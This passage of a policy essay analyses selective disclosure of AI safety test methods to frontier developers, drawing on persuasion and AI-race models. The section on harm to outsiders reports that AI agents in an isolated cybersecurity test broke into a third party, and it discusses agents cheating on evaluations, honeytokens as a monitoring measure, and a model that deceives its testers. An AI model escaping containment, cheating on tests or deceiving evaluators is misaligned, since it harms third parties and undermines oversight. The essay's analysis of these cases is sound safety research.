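
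The table assumes that one trial is enough. The last two columns give each developer's average gain over the 1,000 methods.

| Arrangement | Useful methods known by the second year | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intermediary publishes everything | 75 | 45 | 45 |
| One recommendation to all five | 145 | 0 | 87 |
| Private recommendations, with one developer testing each unconfirmed method | 300 | 16 | 180 |
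| Developers openly divide the unconfirmed methods among themselves | 300 | 16 | 180 |

The only policy that still works when developers compare notes finds nearly twice as many useful methods as publishing everything, but it leaves each developer slightly worse off over the two years, with 87 points instead of 90. By Che and Hörner's formula, unwarranted recommendations raise total welfare here only if later benefits count for at least 1.07 times as much as the first year's, and one more year of use would be enough to meet that condition.

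With private recommendations, the intermediary picks one developer at random to test each unconfirmed method. Each developer therefore receives unwarranted recommendations for 185 of the 925 methods, or 20 percent. That share is well below the cap, so even the first year brings a small gain. But the policy stops working as soon as developers talk to each other.

The last arrangement achieves the same result without secrecy. The intermediary publishes what it knows, and the developers agree to split the unconfirmed methods and report their findings to each other. Each developer loses 29 points on its own share and gains 135 the next year from all five shares. Selective disclosure is meant for strangers who choose once and can't make such an agreement, but five large companies can. The agreement would still need a way to stop members from skipping their share.

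More research would also help. If the intermediary confirmed half of the useful methods instead of a quarter and published everything, developers would know of 150 in the first year, which is more than they would know of in the second year if it sent all developers a single recommendation.

### Whether the conditions hold

A planner also needs to know roughly what its agents know. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations that developers cite in 75 system cards, the reports they publish about their models, and finds that 68 percent were internal. So a developer may well have already tried something like the new method. Suppose that experience has lowered its estimate of new methods' chances from 30 to 20 percent. Under the 31 percent rule, a recommendation would raise that estimate only to 28 percent, so the developer would ignore every recommendation, including the warranted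 ones. To persuade this developer, the intermediary would have to cut its unwarranted recommendations to 13 percent, but it wouldn't know that unless it knew the developer's estimate had fallen.

Chakarov and colleagues deal with refusals by repeating the recommendation until an uninformed agent accepts it. With five developers, the intermediary could not make many attempts. The developers also know much better than the intermediary what a delay would cost them, and when costs are private, full transparency can be the best policy.

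Developers deal with the intermediary for years, so each has a reason to wait for the others to test first. In Che and Hörner's film example, the possibility of waiting ruled out nearly all unwarranted recommendations, and it could do the same here.

Developers who deal with the intermediary for a long time might learn whether it keeps to its rule. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies this kind of learning, using the example of a planner who issues safety alerts. The planner has to balance hiding information against making its scheme easy to learn. New test methods are probably too rare for developers to learn much. If the intermediary keeps to the rule, 40 percent of the methods it recommends are useful, compared with 30 percent if it recommends everything. After ten recommendations, a developer will have found two or fewer useful methods 17 percent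 of the time in the first case and 38 percent in the second, so even a run that bad would be weak evidence that the intermediary had broken its rule.

The intermediary therefore needs another way to commit itself. It could, for example, deposit its research findings and the result of each lottery with an outside party and publish them two years later. Even a well-meaning intermediary needs to commit itself. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that an AI that wants to help someone can leave that person worse off if it chooses its message after seeing the facts. In one example, the AI knows whether a defender is strong. It announces strength whenever the defender is strong, because this deters an attack, but its silence then reveals when the defender is weak. On average, the defender would do better if the AI had committed to saying nothing. Similarly, an intermediary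 that publishes good results to help one developer casts suspicion on the others.

### Whether a developer gains from a useful test

The example has so far assumed that developers want useful tests, but they may not, because finding a fault may delay their own release, create a duty to report it, or give a future plaintiff evidence that the company knew about it. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to warn that AI companies may have incentives to prevent, conceal or distort information about risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors in a race to advanced AI undervalue waiting because they fear coming second.

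In the worked case, if dealing with the faults found by a useful test costs half of the test's value to the developer, the cap on unwarranted recommendations falls from 31 to 3 percent. If the cost exceeds 60 percent of that value, the developer won't run even a method that the intermediary has confirmed.

Developers have some reason to look for faults, since a fault discovered after release may harm them far more than a delay would. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes OpenAI's concern, stated in its charter, about a race that leaves too little time for safety precautions, and proposes that the companies collaborate on safety research. But developers also have to act on what they find. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a race model to the White House accord and concludes that the accord's audits lower risk only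 by increasing safety effort.

If selective disclosure works at all, it will probably work best for tests that reveal faults a developer can fix in a few days. It is least likely to work for tests that could stop a release, which may be the most important tests.

The intermediary's own aims also matter. Slivkins notes that the planner is often a company but assumes its goals are typically well aligned with everyone's welfare. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that developers fund some of the outside organizations that help evaluate them. An intermediary funded by developers might recommend tests that are unlikely to find anything inconvenient for them.

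### What race models say about revealing rivals' results

An intermediary that holds several developers' results must also decide how much to tell each developer about its rivals. Researchers have studied the related question of whether a race becomes safer when competitors know how advanced the others are.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, for example, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much teams mind losing and ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a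 disaster.

The table applies their formulas to two teams and gives the chance of disaster.

| Enmity | Highest possible capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks when it is weak, because it expects to be behind. When all teams' capabilities are public, teams take more risks if they are close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams should sometimes share information and sometimes keep it secret, but warn that secrecy can damage the trust needed for agreements.

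In their model, even a tiny lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study states that compete for a dangerous military technology and add an element of luck. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless m exceeds 6. At that level, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

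They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States believed it was far behind the Soviet Union and rushed to catch up, but in 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Public information can also speed up a race, as when the launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space.

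In both models, competitors choose their level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

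Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 4 percent a year if they raced, and by 2 percent if they kept pace with safety research. If racing also carries a constant risk of disaster above 2 percent a year, both firms do better by pacing. Each may still race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal progress until release, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

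These models are about capabilities, but test results can also reveal capabilities, such as whether an AI system can break into a well-defended network. An intermediary that hides such a result to make its recommendations more persuasive may therefore undermine the openness that mutual restraint depends on. Recommending a test method reveals much less about who is ahead than sharing a result does, so the method is safer to share if small leads are likely to decide the race.

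### Tests can harm outsiders

Safety tests can cause harm, so an unnecessary one risks more than wasted money. During OpenAI's cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part.

Each unwarranted recommendation of such a test would impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and sending the recommendation to all five developers could multiply that risk. The developers' cost of 0.4 doesn't include harm to these outsiders, so incentive compatibility doesn't protect them. Before recommending such a test, the intermediary should make sure that developers can contain it.

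*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses the incident to examine how evaluators might prevent such attacks. One option is to run an evaluation that can't detect cheating and to say so, on the grounds that cheating on a test is better than attacking a third party. But then the evaluators wouldn't know whether the agents had cheated, which defeats the purpose of the test.

A better option is to make agents expect detection. Evaluators can plant honeytokens, false database records that raise an alarm if an intruder uses them. The economist Joshua Gans, whom the paper quotes, argues that the possibility of such records should make AI agents more cautious. This also works by pooling, since an agent can't tell the planted records from the real ones.

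### The case for and against the scheme

The best argument for selective disclosure is that developers have too little reason to try new tests on their own. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes good frontier evaluations as a public good, which private organizations undersupply because much of the benefit goes to regulators, customers and other researchers. An intermediary that can neither order tests nor pay for them can still encourage them by choosing what information to disclose. If developers can contain a test, a wasted one uses up only time and money, whereas a bad treatment can harm a patient's health. Developers are also better able than patients or film viewers to study the disclosure rule and agree to it in advance.

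The most serious objection is that the intermediary would have to withhold hazards. The usual evidence that a test method works is that it finds something dangerous in a real model. Suppose a new method finds that one developer's model deceives its testers. To keep its recommendations ambiguous, the intermediary would have to hide this from the other four developers, although their models may have the same fault. They would be told only to run a method with a 40 percent chance of being useful, and they might take months to run it. By contrast, the planner in the film example conceals only that it doesn't yet know whether a film is good.

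The scheme could also damage the intermediary's credibility. If the intermediary announces the rule, developers know that 60 percent of the methods it recommends are useless. If it keeps the rule secret, many people in a small field have to stay quiet, and once the rule comes out, developers may doubt the intermediary's real warnings too. Companies mostly share their results voluntarily, so those that feel misled could stop, and the intermediary would then lose the information that made the scheme possible.

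Requiring tests would be simpler than selective disclosure, because a requirement doesn't depend on what developers believe and the regulator can publish whatever it knows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses compulsory audits for systems or companies above a certain threshold. It also mentions proposals to shield developers from some liability if they submit to audits, which might make them less afraid of what a test could find.

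But regulators need to know what to require, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak rules can even reduce safety if they apply only to the downstream companies that adapt general-purpose models. In the market model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), enforced minimum safety levels increase investment in safety, but overly strict ones can deter adoption.

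But a law doesn't have to name particular tests. It could require each large developer to try a share of the promising new methods every year and report the results to the intermediary. This would turn the open division of testing in the worked case into a legal requirement, and regulators would learn from the results which tests deserve to become standards.

### Narrower uses

An intermediary could recommend test methods while disclosing every hazard it knows about. This would answer the main objection but make the recommendations less persuasive, because developers who hear about a hazard can often guess which method found it. Suppose 50 of the 75 confirmed methods in the worked case had found a real danger. The intermediary would have to disclose those dangers and could mix unconfirmed methods only with the other 25, which it might have confirmed on models with planted faults. The cap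 on unwarranted recommendations would fall from 31 to 10 percent.

It seems more promising to withhold results for a short time so that developers reach independent conclusions. Several developers could run the same new method without seeing each other's findings. The intermediary could release everything a few weeks later, or immediately if someone discovered a serious hazard. Developers would then avoid relying on a single result that might be wrong, as the investors do when they each buy their own report. The intermediary could tell developers exactly what it was withholding and why.

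An intermediary could also exchange information for tests. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The intermediary could similarly offer developers detailed help with new test methods if they agree to try some of them first. It should not make warnings about hazards conditional on testing, because a developer that refuses to run new tests may need them most.
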